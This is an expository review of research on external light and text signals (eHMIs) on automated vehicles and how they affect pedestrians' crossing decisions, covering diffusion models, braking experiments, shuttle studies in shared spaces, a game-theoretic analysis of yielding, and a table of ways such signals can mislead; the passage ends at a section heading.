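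The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up. Strong evidence produces a high drift and a quick decision, while random noise makes decision times vary. A cautious person has a higher threshold and takes longer. Some models lower the threshold as time passes, to represent growing urgency. In traffic, the drift has to change from moment to moment because the car is moving.

Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, built a model of this kind that includes an eHMI. It starts from an adjusted time to arrival, written here as T:

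T = τ + 0.75(d/u − τ) + 0.59(dτ/dt + 1) + 0.94H

The second term adjusts for distance, where u is the speed at which the pedestrian expects cars to travel, set at 50 km/h. The third term is zero for a car at constant speed and positive for one that is braking. In the last term, H is 1 when the eHMI is on and 0 when it is off. Pekkanen and colleagues estimated the three coefficients from people's crossing times.

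The size of the second coefficient means that, in the fitted model, a pedestrian judges time to arrival about three-quarters from distance, as if every car were doing 50 km/h, and one-quarter from the car's actual time to arrival. The model thus reproduces a pattern in the data. When two cars are the same number of seconds away, people cross more readily in front of the faster one because it is further away.

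T becomes evidence for crossing according to how far it is above or below a critical value of about 1.6 seconds:

s = arctan(0.59(T − 1.64))

The arctangent flattens out at high values, so a very long gap isn't much more convincing than a long one. Finally, the accumulated evidence A changes at the rate

dA/dt = −1.84A + s + noise

and the pedestrian crosses when A passes 0.84. The first term makes old evidence fade.

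In the braking example, the car starts to brake when it is 24.7 metres away and τ is 2.2 seconds. In the formula, the adjustment for distance subtracts 0.3 seconds and braking adds 0.3, so T is also 2.2 seconds. Turning the eHMI on raises T to 3.1 seconds. This more than doubles s, the rate at which new evidence comes in, so the pedestrian will probably step out sooner. The eHMI adds about three times as much to T as braking does, and the braking term stays at 0.3 seconds until the car stops.

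Pekkanen and colleagues first fitted the model to data from 20 people who wore virtual-reality headsets and pressed a button to cross in front of a single car. They then tested it on data from Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which people walked across a simulated street and some of the yielding cars flashed their headlights. For this test, they re-estimated only the eHMI coefficient and one other parameter. On average, the predicted mean crossing times were off by 0.44 seconds for yielding cars without the flash and 0.52 seconds for those with it.

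The model also explains why people tend to cross either early or late when a car yields. Early crossers accept the initial gap and would have crossed even if the car hadn't been yielding. For everyone else, τ shrinks, which makes them less likely to cross until the car has nearly stopped and τ rises sharply. An eHMI is most useful to these late crossers. In the data, the flash had its largest effect when the initial gap was short or medium. When the gap was long, people often set off before the car flashed.

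Without the braking term, the model predicted later crossings than the researchers observed. Pekkanen and colleagues conclude that pedestrians do something like recognising the car's intention, rather than just responding to a lengthening gap. The experiments can't show exactly what people were looking at, because other visual cues change along with τ.

The coefficients are only approximate. Changes in some can offset changes in others with little effect on the fit, and the model applies the same values to everyone. It also predicts some crossings in short gaps where almost nobody crossed. The 0.94-second figure applies to headlight flashes, a signal that British participants already knew. Pekkanen and colleagues left out a group who saw a new light band because the band's effect was considerably smaller.

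Bontje and colleagues find similar weaknesses across the field. Most studies that estimated parameters pooled their participants, and most never tested the model on new data. In several comparisons, models that accumulate evidence performed better than those with a fixed delay or a simple cut-off, but they don't consistently outperform other kinds. Researchers are still refining these models. Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser (2024), in *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions*, compare versions with separate thresholds for crossing and waiting, while Ma, Yan and Ma (2026), in *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, use recordings of brain activity to check a model of how mental load affects the decision.

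### Varying the braking and the signal

Researchers have to vary both the eHMI and the car's motion to separate their effects. *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians* (Dey, Matviienko and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that did this with a real car on a test track. The car's light band was off, showed only that the car was driving itself, or signalled that it was yielding. Participants moved a slider to show how willing they were to cross, but did not cross.

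Lau and colleagues describe three braking profiles, each ending with the car stopped 5 metres from the participant. In the gentle version, the car braked steadily from 45 metres away. In the early version, it braked hard from 45 metres and then rolled slowly towards the participant. In the aggressive version, it braked hard from 24 metres. The distances and deceleration rates imply an approach speed of about 50 km/h and a rolling speed of about 19 km/h after the early braking.

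The yielding signal made people more willing to cross when the car braked gently or early. Lee and colleagues report that it had no effect when the car braked aggressively or kept its speed. The signal helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop, for example when rolling forward at 19 km/h. When the light band and the car's motion conflicted, people went by the motion.

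Lau and colleagues let 43 participants cross a closed track in Braunschweig as a van with a hidden driver and blacked-out windows approached at 30 km/h. The van braked either early, from 27.5 metres away, or late and harder, from 20 metres, and stopped 7.5 metres away. A cyan light band on the van was off, steadily lit to show that the van was driving itself, or pulsing to show that it was yielding. The pulsing always began at 27.5 metres, whether the van braked early or late. The researchers explained the signals and ran practice trials beforehand, and participants wore earmuffs so that they couldn't hear the electric van slowing down.

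On average, participants started crossing 1.52 seconds after the van began braking with the pulsing band, 2.50 seconds after with no eHMI and 2.66 seconds after with the steady band. The difference of about one second with the pulsing band is large, at roughly 1.2 times the standard deviation between participants. The state of the eHMI accounted for 65% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the design (partial eta squared = 0.65). The steady band didn't help people start sooner, and they felt slightly less safe about the van's behaviour with it than with no eHMI. They had learned to expect pulsing from a yielding van, so the lack of pulsing may have worried them.

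The researchers measured how soon people crossed from the moment the van braked. In the late-braking condition, the van was already 7.5 metres closer by then, so the shorter times in that condition don't by themselves show that people crossed sooner. The van takes 0.9 seconds to cover that distance at 30 km/h, and adding this to the late-braking times means both conditions are measured from when the van was 27.5 metres away.

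| Light band | Early braking | Late braking, from the start of braking | Late braking, from 27.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.06 s | 1.94 s | 2.84 s |
| Pulsing | 1.96 s | 1.08 s | 1.98 s |

When times are measured from this common starting point, most of the difference between early and late braking disappears. With the pulsing band, people set off about two seconds after the pulsing started, whether the van braked early or late. They seem to have timed their crossing by the light, which isn't what Dey and colleagues found. In the late-braking condition, seven participants set off before the van began to brake.

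The difference is probably due in part to participants' training and to the instruction to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was going to yield. The light band also never pulsed without the van stopping, so participants had no reason to doubt it. In the two trials where the van drove past, the light band was off, and the researchers had warned participants that such trials would occur.

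Because people set off a second earlier with the pulsing band, the van was farther away but moving faster when they stepped out. In the early-braking condition, the mean times imply that it was 14.5 metres away and travelling at 18 km/h, compared with about 10 metres and 11 km/h without an eHMI. That is safe enough if the van does stop, but it still has more braking to do.

### Familiar and unfamiliar signals

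Lee and colleagues told their 40 participants in the Leeds simulator nothing about the eHMI. Participants tried to cross between two cars, the second of which yielded in half of the trials. Twenty people sometimes saw the yielding car flash its headlights, and the other 20 sometimes saw a cyan light band pulse around its windscreen. Each person completed 144 trials in three blocks. The car approached at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and the gap between the cars ranged from two to five seconds.

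From the first block on, people crossed about one second earlier with the headlight flash than without it. The light band made no difference until participants had seen it in at least 12 trials, and then they crossed only about 0.2 seconds earlier. The flash was visible from further away, but Lee and colleagues don't think this explains the whole difference. British drivers often flash their headlights to give way, although this is against the official rules.

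Slowly pulsing cyan light bands saved one second in Braunschweig and 0.2 seconds in Leeds. The most obvious difference between the experiments, though not the only one, is that only the participants in Braunschweig knew what the pulsing meant. Lau and colleagues also report a BMW simulator study in which the choice of eHMI didn't affect how soon people started crossing, but explaining the eHMI beforehand made them start earlier. An unexplained light may give pedestrians no evidence of what the car will do, at least for the first dozen encounters.

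### Other experiments on crossing time

Other teams have found similar time savings. *Automated vehicles in urban traffic* (2020) describes a virtual-reality experiment at the Technical University of Munich that combined six ways a car could approach with two eHMI states. People started crossing noticeably sooner when the eHMI signalled that the car was yielding. They tended to prefer early braking, but it didn't consistently save time.

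In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), an eHMI on a yielding car cut the time pedestrians took to make a crossing decision by about one second. They took 8.4 seconds on average when the car yielded and 7.5 seconds when it drove past and they could cross behind it, so the eHMI roughly offset the delay. A car that yields without making this clear may therefore save a pedestrian no time.

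In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, 23 people watched videos of three braking styles, with and without a text display, and swiped on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross. More aggressive braking made them less willing, and the text partly offset this effect. Dey and colleagues found no such benefit under aggressive braking, perhaps because people take more risks when using a tablet than when standing beside a track. In both experiments, the eHMI had more effect when the car's intention was ambiguous.

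Experiments have had mixed results on whether an eHMI makes pedestrians start crossing earlier. Lau and colleagues describe an experiment by Faas and colleagues in which a real car approached at 30 km/h and braked from 25 metres. People felt safer and trusted the car more with an eHMI. They started crossing earliest when the eHMI showed the car's intention and latest without an eHMI, but the differences in starting time weren't statistically significant. In a similar experiment by Loew and colleagues, people started significantly earlier with an eHMI.

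### Does the motion already suffice?

De Winter and Dodou's first argument against eHMIs is that a vehicle's motion dominates pedestrians' decisions, so there is no gap for an eHMI to fill. Lau and colleagues cite a 2017 field experiment by Clamann, Aubert and Cummings among the evidence that pedestrians rely mainly on motion. The findings of Dey and colleagues also support this argument, because an eHMI couldn't persuade people to cross in front of a car that kept its speed. In Braunschweig and Leeds, where people actually crossed, they also managed to do so without an eHMI.

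This shows that pedestrians can use a car's motion alone to decide when to cross, but an earlier signal would still save time for those who wait until the car has almost stopped. De Winter and Dodou's first argument for external interfaces is that a signal can arrive before the car's motion is clear, and most of the timing experiments support this. The benefit is about one second for a signal that people understand, which is roughly what the braking example suggests.

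Saving one second is a small convenience for a pedestrian. Pekkanen and colleagues point out that the people in the vehicle would typically save more, because a car takes time to slow down and speed up again. A taxi company may therefore have more to gain from an eHMI than the pedestrians who have to act on it.

De Winter and Dodou also argue in favour of eHMIs because a car's motion is ambiguous. They cite a study of European crashes by Habibovic and Davidsson, which found that in 36 of 56 crashes at junctions, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them and would adjust. An eHMI that lit up only when the car was yielding might have warned some of these people by staying dark, but only if they had known to look for it. De Winter and Dodou also suggest building vehicles that detect people reliably and slow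 down, which would prevent such crashes without requiring the pedestrian to do anything.

De Winter and Dodou doubt that companies can easily make the car's motion clearer instead of adding a signal. In an online experiment by Sripada and colleagues, 1,104 people watched a car move sideways within its lane to show that it was going to stop. A move towards the pedestrian made people slightly more inclined to think that the car would stop, but few understood it as a signal. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error. Pedestrians would have to learn what an unfamiliar movement means, as they would with an unfamiliar light.

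The other main objection, which De Winter and Dodou quote from Norman and Emmenegger, is that messages on many vehicles would scatter people's attention and could make them miss a critical message. Most of the timing experiments can't test this, because participants have only one relevant car to watch. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing it in a virtual-reality experiment with 40 people, who each took part as a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist. As pedestrians, they faced a mixture of automated and human-driven cars, sometimes with bystanders nearby or a cyclist crossing their path.

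The distractions affected people's ratings, but the eHMI still made them feel safer, trust the cars more and find the task less demanding. Its benefits didn't depend significantly on the distractions or on whether people were walking, cycling or driving, except in ratings of usability. This suggests that an eHMI can still help when there is other traffic to watch. The result doesn't rule out the problem Norman and Emmenegger describe, which would arise when several cars signal different things to different people.

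The dispute is partly about which encounters to count. Colley and colleagues studied yielding because a car's motion is least informative then. A car that starts to slow may be giving way, being cautious or responding to something else. Critics who count all encounters find that motion is nearly always enough for pedestrians to judge what the car will do, while supporters who look at the seconds between the start of braking and the stop find that it often isn't. Both findings can be right, and together they support using an eHMI that lights up only during those seconds.

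### Why virtual reality shows clearer benefits

Tran and colleagues report clearer benefits in virtual reality, perhaps partly because it weakens the motion cues. One second after a car is 40 metres away, the difference between braking and holding a constant speed is 0.15 degrees, or about two pixels in a headset that shows 15 pixels per degree. A lamp that changes colour or starts to pulse is much easier to see, so people have more reason to use it.

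An eHMI lamp may be easier to see in virtual reality than on a real street. Lau and colleagues note that light emission differs between the two, which may affect how visible an eHMI is. A designer can make a simulated lamp equally clear in every trial, but sunlight and reflections can make a real one harder to see.

Simulators also make small effects easier to detect. Lee and colleagues could compare each person's responses across 144 trials, but a pedestrian on a real street usually meets the test car once. If crossing onset times vary between people by about 0.8 seconds, as they did in Braunschweig, a street study would need roughly 250 people in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a reduction of 0.2 seconds. About a dozen per condition would be enough for a reduction of one second. Times probably vary more on a real street than on a test track, so these numbers are probably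 too low.

However, the results don't divide neatly between virtual and physical experiments. The Braunschweig trial used a real van and found one of the clearest benefits, while BMW's simulator study found no difference between eHMIs. What participants know and what else they have to look at may matter more than whether the car is real. Unlike passers-by, the Braunschweig participants knew what the light meant, had nothing else to watch and had been asked to respond to the van.

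That would explain why results from ordinary traffic are much weaker. De Winter and Dodou report a hidden-driver study by Shutko and colleagues in which pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had an eHMI. That result fits the unnoticed light strip in Cefkin's trial and the steady walking pace at Nottingham, where most crossings were at zebras and an eHMI could save little waiting time.

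*Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* followed 21 people over three sessions in a controlled outdoor setting. With experience, they felt safer about crossing close to a yielding vehicle that had an eHMI showing its status, what it had detected and its intention to yield. The benefit of an eHMI may therefore grow with familiarity, and single-session trials with unprepared participants could understate it.

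The largest such trial that de Winter and Dodou describe took place at an airport, where Monzel and colleagues fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles for three and a half months. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), the 197 participating staff rated the frequency of their positive experiences at 3.35 and their negative ones at 1.99. They saw the lights as a way to understand and predict what the vehicles would do. The ratings come from people who worked around the same vehicles every day, and they don't show whether anyone crossed sooner.

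## Why shared spaces make the strongest case

In most of the timing experiments, a car approached a pedestrian at the kerb along a lane, and the main uncertainty was whether it would stop. More is uncertain in a shared space, which is a street or square where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles mix with few kerbs, markings or signals, and people negotiate who goes first. Designers deliberately make the layout ambiguous to keep drivers alert and make pedestrians feel welcome.

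*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (2023), a review in the journal Sensors, describes three types of street that are called shared spaces in Britain. A pedestrian-prioritised street has a level surface and no obvious carriageway. An informal street has a visible carriageway but few or no traffic lights and zebra crossings. An enhanced street keeps conventional traffic controls but has less clutter and more benches and trees. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of shared space, so a finding from one may not apply to another. The review also notes that developers will often introduce driverless shuttles on campuses and in city centres, so they will have to deal with shared spaces early.

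### Why a slow vehicle is hard to read

On an ordinary street, a traffic light or zebra crossing settles who should go first, and the lane shows where a car is heading. In a shared space, a vehicle can come from any side. Its low speed also delays braking, the most useful motion cue.

With braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs 13.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 1.5 metres from 10 km/h. A shuttle travelling at 10 km/h, 8 metres from a pedestrian, can therefore keep its speed for another 2.3 seconds and still stop in time. Until it brakes, its motion doesn't show whether it will yield. Even if it brakes more gently, at 1 metre per second squared, there is no visible difference for the first 1.5 seconds. Low speed isn't a clear sign of yielding either, because the vehicle may be creeping through the crowd or waiting for someone else.

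*Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 66 encounters between human drivers and pedestrians in a station car park in Leeds, where cars generally travelled below 25 km/h. In 27 encounters the driver slowed without stopping, which was the most common response and also the least clear. The driver stopped in 20 encounters and did neither in 19. Pedestrians went first in 65% of encounters and drivers in 20%, while in the rest nobody had to give way. Of the 18 groups of pedestrians, 15 went first and none gave way to a car.

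Pedestrians and drivers were both unsure what the other would do. When the pedestrian did not look towards the car, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping. When the pedestrian did look, only 12 of 43 drivers did so, and the others either stopped or kept going. Uttley and colleagues think a look prompts the driver to make a clear decision, although it didn't make the pedestrian any more likely to go first. An eHMI can reduce only the pedestrian's uncertainty.

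Gestures were more common in shared space than on ordinary streets. Pedestrians gestured in 17% of encounters, and six of the 52 drivers whose hands the observers could see also gestured. Some gestures only expressed thanks, but others showed who should go. This modestly supports the idea that explicit signals matter more where no rule settles priority.

### The safety argument, link by link

The argument for eHMIs in shared spaces is that a vehicle's intention is ambiguous, so people sometimes misjudge it. A misjudgement then leads either to a conflict, in which two road users are on course to collide, or to a deadlock. An eHMI is supposed to prevent both outcomes by removing the ambiguity.

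There is good evidence that pedestrians find a vehicle's path ambiguous in shared spaces. The Sensors review describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people faced a line of slow driverless pods. They were more willing to cross through a gap of a given size in a shared space than on a single-lane road, though this difference shrank as the pods went faster. Yet they reported feeling less safe in the shared space because they were unsure of the pods' path.

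The evidence linking misjudgement to collisions comes from general traffic rather than shared spaces specifically. Uttley and colleagues cite an analysis of 475 pedestrian collisions by Otte, Jänsch and Haasper. In more than half, either nobody signalled some safety-critical information to the pedestrian or the pedestrian failed to recognise it. The junction crashes that Habibovic and Davidsson studied are consistent with this, but both sets of crashes involved human drivers.

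Evidence of deadlocks is anecdotal. In *What externally presented information do VRUs require* (2018), Merat, Louw and colleagues mention standstills between a Google car and a cyclist, and between driverless shuttles and people on a busy seafront in Sardinia (VRUs are vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists). The shuttles couldn't steer around an obstacle, so they stood still until the person moved or the operator on board intervened. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happened.

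The last step in the argument, that eHMIs reduce conflicts or deadlocks, is the weakest. The Sensors review concludes that there is too little research on eHMIs in shared spaces, on their effects on cyclists, and on their possible harms.

### What people near driverless shuttles wanted to know

The Sardinian shuttles belonged to CityMobil2, a European project that demonstrated small driverless vehicles in several cities. Between November 2014 and February 2016, Merat and colleagues surveyed 664 pedestrians and cyclists at three of its sites: La Rochelle in France (204 respondents), a university campus in Lausanne in Switzerland (145) and Trikala in Greece (315). All had ridden in a shuttle at least once, and 82% had encountered one one to five times. The shuttles travelled at around 10 km/h.

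Respondents looked at two edited photographs of a shuttle among pedestrians, one with a marked lane for the shuttle and one without. More people thought the shuttle had priority when it had a marked lane. Without the lane, most thought pedestrians had priority. Respondents in Trikala were more divided about the marked lane than those elsewhere. At all three sites, respondents felt less safe without the markings, even though they expected to go first.

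They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was to receive each of five kinds of information from the shuttle. The table gives the averages.

| Information | Without lane markings | With lane markings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 |

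Overall, respondents wanted every message about equally except speed, which they may have wanted less because they could already see how fast the shuttle was going. Merat and colleagues call detection the most important message, but the ratings don't support this. Without markings, turning and stopping both scored slightly higher than detection, and with markings, stopping and detection scored almost the same. People in La Rochelle did favour detection, along with turning. The survey is therefore evidence that people want to know the vehicle has detected them, but not that they want this more than they want to know what it will do next.

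Removing the lane had the largest effect on the rating for turning, which makes sense because a lane shows pedestrians where a vehicle will go. But eHMI designers have concentrated on yielding, as Dey and colleagues' taxonomy shows. Indicators already show that a vehicle will turn, though they can't show a curved path through a crowd.

*What information do cyclists and pedestrians want*, a set of slides by Merat (2016), reports similar complaints from a focus group. Participants found the shuttle's direction of travel unclear, weren't sure who had priority, and would have preferred markings. They also worried that people, especially those with impaired sight, couldn't locate a vehicle with no engine noise. In the survey, respondents in La Rochelle and Trikala preferred a sound to a light to signal detection and setting off, whereas those in Lausanne preferred a light for detection.

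### What the shuttles' cameras recorded

In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) analysed about 23 hours of video from cameras on the CityMobil2 shuttles and classified 516 encounters by what the other road user did. Most of the route in La Rochelle was a wide shared space, while in Trikala the shuttle mainly had its own lane.

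| What the other road user did | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 140 | 85 |
| Crossed ahead of it | 61 | 125 |
| Changed course | 27 | 36 |
| Stopped to let it go first | 15 | 22 |
| "Tested" it | 2 | 3 |

In La Rochelle, more than half of the encounters involved someone passing alongside the shuttle. Madigan and colleagues suggest that people there could adjust their route from a distance and avoid crossing directly in front of it. A shared space with enough room thus lets people avoid many of the negotiations that an eHMI is meant to help with. People over 55 in La Rochelle were more likely than others to stop for the shuttle, so a clear yielding signal might save them more waiting than younger people.

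The videos contained 14 near misses, five in La Rochelle and nine in Trikala. Madigan and colleagues report this as roughly one every three hours, but 14 in 23 hours is one every 100 minutes. The rate was lower in La Rochelle, with one every 129 minutes, than in Trikala, with one every 84. There were too few cases, and the towns were too different, to show that sharing space is safer, but these rates don't support the assumption that it is more dangerous.

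The near misses in La Rochelle also don't look much like cases of people misjudging what the shuttle would do. A cyclist cut across just ahead of it. A woman sitting on the kerb stood up and stepped into its path. Near the cafés, groups were walking along the road with their backs to the shuttle, and a woman with a pram took longer than the others to get out of the way. Another group walked towards the shuttle and moved aside, but stayed close to it. A group standing at a corner was slow to move. A yielding lamp might have mattered to the cyclist, but it could hardly have helped the people facing the other way, though a sound might have.

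Trikala provides better examples for the safety argument. Two near misses happened at the same pedestrian crossing, where people evidently believed they had right of way and the shuttle did not appear to stop completely. Madigan and colleagues think this may have added to the pedestrians' uncertainty. They also suggest that people may have assumed the shuttles would give way because they were moving slowly. An eHMI could have corrected that impression, but the shuttle could also have done so by stopping at the crossing.

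Video of shuttles without eHMIs can't show what an eHMI would have changed. Feng, Farah and van Arem (2023) studied that question in virtual reality in *Effect of eHMI on pedestrian road crossing behavior in shared space*. The method's main weakness is that a headset blurs small changes in a car's motion, but this matters less at short range. If a shuttle 1.8 metres wide starts to brake gently at 10 km/h from 8 metres away, after one second it spans about 1.7 degrees less of the pedestrian's view than if it had kept its speed. At 40 metres, the equivalent difference for a faster car was 0.15 degrees. The difficulty in a shared space is that braking may start late, not that people can't see it.

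### Yielding as a game

A simple game shows why cautious parties can get stuck waiting for each other and how reliable a signal has to be. A pedestrian and an automated vehicle reach the same spot at the same time, and each can go or wait. Waiting is a loss of 1 unit and a collision is a loss of 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the company that operates the vehicle bears the vehicle's losses. In each cell, the pedestrian's loss comes first.

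| | Vehicle waits | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 1 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If q is the probability that the vehicle goes, walking costs the pedestrian 1,000q on average, and waiting costs 1. Walking pays only if

1,000q < 1, or q < 0.001

The pedestrian therefore has to be more than 99.9% sure that the vehicle will wait. The highest acceptable chance that it goes is the loss from waiting divided by the loss from a collision, so a more impatient pedestrian accepts more risk. Someone who expects a long deadlock, with a loss of 10, would accept a 1% chance that the vehicle goes.

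The game has two stable outcomes in which one party goes and the other waits. A traffic light or zebra crossing selects one of them. Without such a rule, there is also an equilibrium in which each party goes with a probability of 0.001, so both wait 99.8% of the time. Real people edge forward and watch for a reaction, so they do much better. Still, two parties who both fear a collision and can't coordinate will mostly wait.

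**A truthful yielding signal.** Suppose the pedestrian thinks the vehicle is equally likely to go or wait. If a lamp lights up whenever the vehicle will wait, and never otherwise, then q falls to zero when it is lit and the pedestrian can walk. The vehicle still loses 1 by waiting, but the pedestrian no longer does. Now suppose the lamp also lights up in a fraction f of the cases where the vehicle goes. The probability that the vehicle goes when the lamp is lit is then f/(1 + f), which is below 0.001 only if f is no more than about one in 1,000. Anyone who walks based only on a less reliable lamp is overtrusting it, although in practice they can also check whether the vehicle is slowing.

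A detection lamp is worth less in this game. It lowers q only if vehicles that have detected someone nearly always wait for them.

**A vehicle that always stops.** If everyone knows that automated vehicles always stop, q is zero without any signal, and everyone walks. Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in 2018. The operator then has a problem, because the vehicle can move only when there is a break in the flow of people. If people arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second and the vehicle needs a clear period of T seconds, its average wait is

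(e^λT − 1 − λT)/λ

With T at 4 seconds, the vehicle waits about 2 seconds on average if one person arrives every five seconds, 9 seconds if one arrives every two seconds, and 50 seconds if one arrives every second. A yielding signal does not shorten these waits, and could lengthen them by encouraging people to cross who would otherwise have held back.

A sign reading "not stopping" would get the vehicle through if people believed it. But a pedestrian can reason that the vehicle will brake if they step out while it still has room to stop, because a collision is 1,000 times as bad for the operator as stopping. The operator would also gain from showing the sign on a vehicle that was ready to stop, so the sign is weak evidence that the vehicle won't stop. A yielding message is easier to believe, since an operator gains nothing by inviting someone into the path of a vehicle that is about to drive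 on.

Low speed weakens the threat further. At 10 km/h the vehicle needs only about 1.5 metres to stop, so it almost always has room. Human drivers pose a more convincing threat because they may be careless or stubborn. In interviews by Sucha, cited by Madigan and colleagues, drivers described refusing to slow down, speeding up or moving towards the middle of the road to make pedestrians yield. No responsible company could program its vehicles to do the same.

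So far, people haven't exploited driverless shuttles as much as the game predicts. In only five of the 516 encounters in the CityMobil2 videos did someone test the vehicle, such as a man who jumped out to see if it would stop. In 37, someone stopped to let the shuttle go first. They may have been polite, or they may not have been 99.9% sure that it would stop. Both the courtesy and the doubt could change once people have met the vehicles hundreds of times. An honest signal that the vehicle is about to set off, followed by a pause, relies on people's willingness to take turns rather than on fear, which seems a better basis for a message in a crowded square.

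### One message, many readers

The game has two players, but a shuttle in a square may have a dozen people around it. Suppose it slows for a woman with a pram and its light band begins to pulse. A man to the left and a cyclist behind her see the same light. By the time the woman is clear, the man may have assumed the light was meant for him and stepped out. The message "stopping" is true for everyone who reads it, while "walk" may not be. But "stopping" doesn't show how long the vehicle will stay put. A design that points at one person avoids this confusion but leaves the others unsure whether the vehicle has detected them.

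Driverless taxis and shuttles also pick up passengers. *Designing Interactions with Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios* (2024) examines vehicles that show several messages at once, and how people perceive multiple such vehicles in a shared space. It treats crossing and pick-up as different situations because someone looking for their ride needs different information from the vehicle than someone trying to get past it.

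When a pedestrian faces several vehicles, each eHMI normally signals only for the vehicle that carries it. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 32 people encountered vehicles with linked eHMIs that gave pedestrians unified information. The linked eHMIs made people feel safer and cross more cautiously than separate eHMIs or none did. This combination is unusual, because eHMIs more often make people set off sooner. Parts of the design, notably the colour red, confused participants or made them uncomfortable. The idea also depends on every relevant vehicle being in the network, and a human-driven van or a bicycle would not be.

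Colley and colleagues tested whether a single signal can serve different kinds of road user, though on roads and at junctions rather than in a shared space. As pedestrians, participants crossed a two-lane road, with automated and human-driven cars in the near lane and only human-driven cars in the far lane. As drivers, they turned left at a four-way junction with no signs or traffic lights. As cyclists, they rode straight on at a three-way junction while automated cars turned right across their path. The eHMI was a cyan light band on all four sides of the automated car, which always gave way.

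All three groups felt safer with the eHMI, and the average safety rating rose from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from −3 to +3. Drivers entered the junction sooner with it, after 13.8 seconds compared with 15.1, but cyclists took longer, at 20.2 seconds compared with 18.8. Pedestrians did not step out significantly sooner. Based on these results, Colley and colleagues recommend a single eHMI design for all three groups, which is reasonable for comfort but less clearly justified for traffic flow.

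Of these experiments, the drivers' task comes closest to testing the deadlock link. The cars at the junction were positioned so that, under German priority rules, each had to wait for another. The saving of 1.3 seconds suggests that a signal can help resolve such a standoff, at least between vehicles. The paper presents the signal as unexplained, but before trials with the eHMI, participants read an introduction saying that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. The experiment also didn't test what happens when two people each think the same signal is meant for them, because the bystanders were simulated.

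Even when a message reaches everyone, some people may understand it better than others. In *Study on the Impact of eHMI*, an online survey of 895 people about cycling near automated vehicles, younger cyclists responded to and understood eHMI signals better than older cyclists. Respondents with more education were also better at using the information. Respondents answered questions about described scenarios, so the results show at most who might need more help with a signal on the street.

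### Slower vehicles, clearer stops and different streets

Lower speed is the simplest alternative to an eHMI, but shuttles in shared spaces are already slow, so slowing them further would help little. A vehicle at 10 km/h has one-ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, and it can stop for people who have their backs turned and would not see a lamp. However, slowness is also part of the reason shuttles' intentions are hard to read. Uttley and colleagues cite research linking lower speeds to more conflicts between road users, though these conflicts should usually be less serious.

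Clearer stopping deals with the ambiguity more directly. A shuttle at 10 km/h that starts to brake 8 metres from a pedestrian can stop 2 metres short at only 0.64 metres per second squared, which is comfortable for passengers, but the pedestrian may be slow to notice such gentle braking. An eHMI can support the braking with a lamp that confirms the stop has begun. Reading distance is also less of a problem than on a faster road. Letters 10 cm high, which a pedestrian can read at a glance from about 17 metres, stay readable for six seconds as a shuttle approaches at 10 km/h, compared with two seconds for a car at 30 km/h.

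Operators can make stopping clearer without waiting for the public to learn a new signal, and a full stop means the same to a child, a tourist and a cyclist. However, full stops make journeys longer, particularly if the shuttle stops for everyone who comes near.

Changing the street can remove some encounters. Width seems to matter, since people in La Rochelle and Trikala were more likely to travel close beside the shuttle where the route was narrow. Cyclists did this more than other road users. Madigan and colleagues recommend enough space for people and vehicles to keep to separate paths. The survey respondents also wanted to know where the shuttle was going, and a marked lane would show this even to people who don't understand the shuttle's lights.

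A marked lane has a drawback that an eHMI doesn't. In the survey, marking one led more people to think that the shuttle had priority, but a shared space is meant to let pedestrians move freely. A city that wants to preserve that freedom has reason to leave out the lane, make its shuttles stop early and completely, and use a lamp to confirm that they are stopping.

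## How external signals can mislead

A pedestrian who uses a lamp to confirm that a shuttle is stopping may walk into the shuttle's path if the lamp is wrong. An eHMI can also mislead when it works as intended, because people may misunderstand its message or apply it to another car. The table shows where in an encounter each failure arises and the usual proposals for addressing it.

| Failure | Where it arises | How it shows | Proposed remedy |
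|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal | Sensors, prediction or planning | The lamp signals yielding but the car drives on | Signal only after braking has begun, or go dark when uncertain |
| Late signal | The trigger rule | The car has been slowing for some time before the lamp lights up | Signal earlier |
| Signal contradicts motion | Between the planner, the lamp and the brakes | For example, a car stops while showing "don't walk" | Teach people to check the motion |
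| Right about this car, wrong about the next lane | The pedestrian's view of the whole street | One car yields and another doesn't | Describe the vehicle instead of instructing |
| Misread signal | The pedestrian's interpretation | People take the same display to mean different things | Use one standard |
| Absence taken as a message | The pedestrian's interpretation | The lamp is dark | Teach people what a dark lamp means |

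Some of these remedies cause other failures in the table. For example, a lamp that lights up only once the car is braking gives pedestrians a late signal, and pedestrians have to guess why a lamp has turned off.

### A yielding signal on a car that drives on

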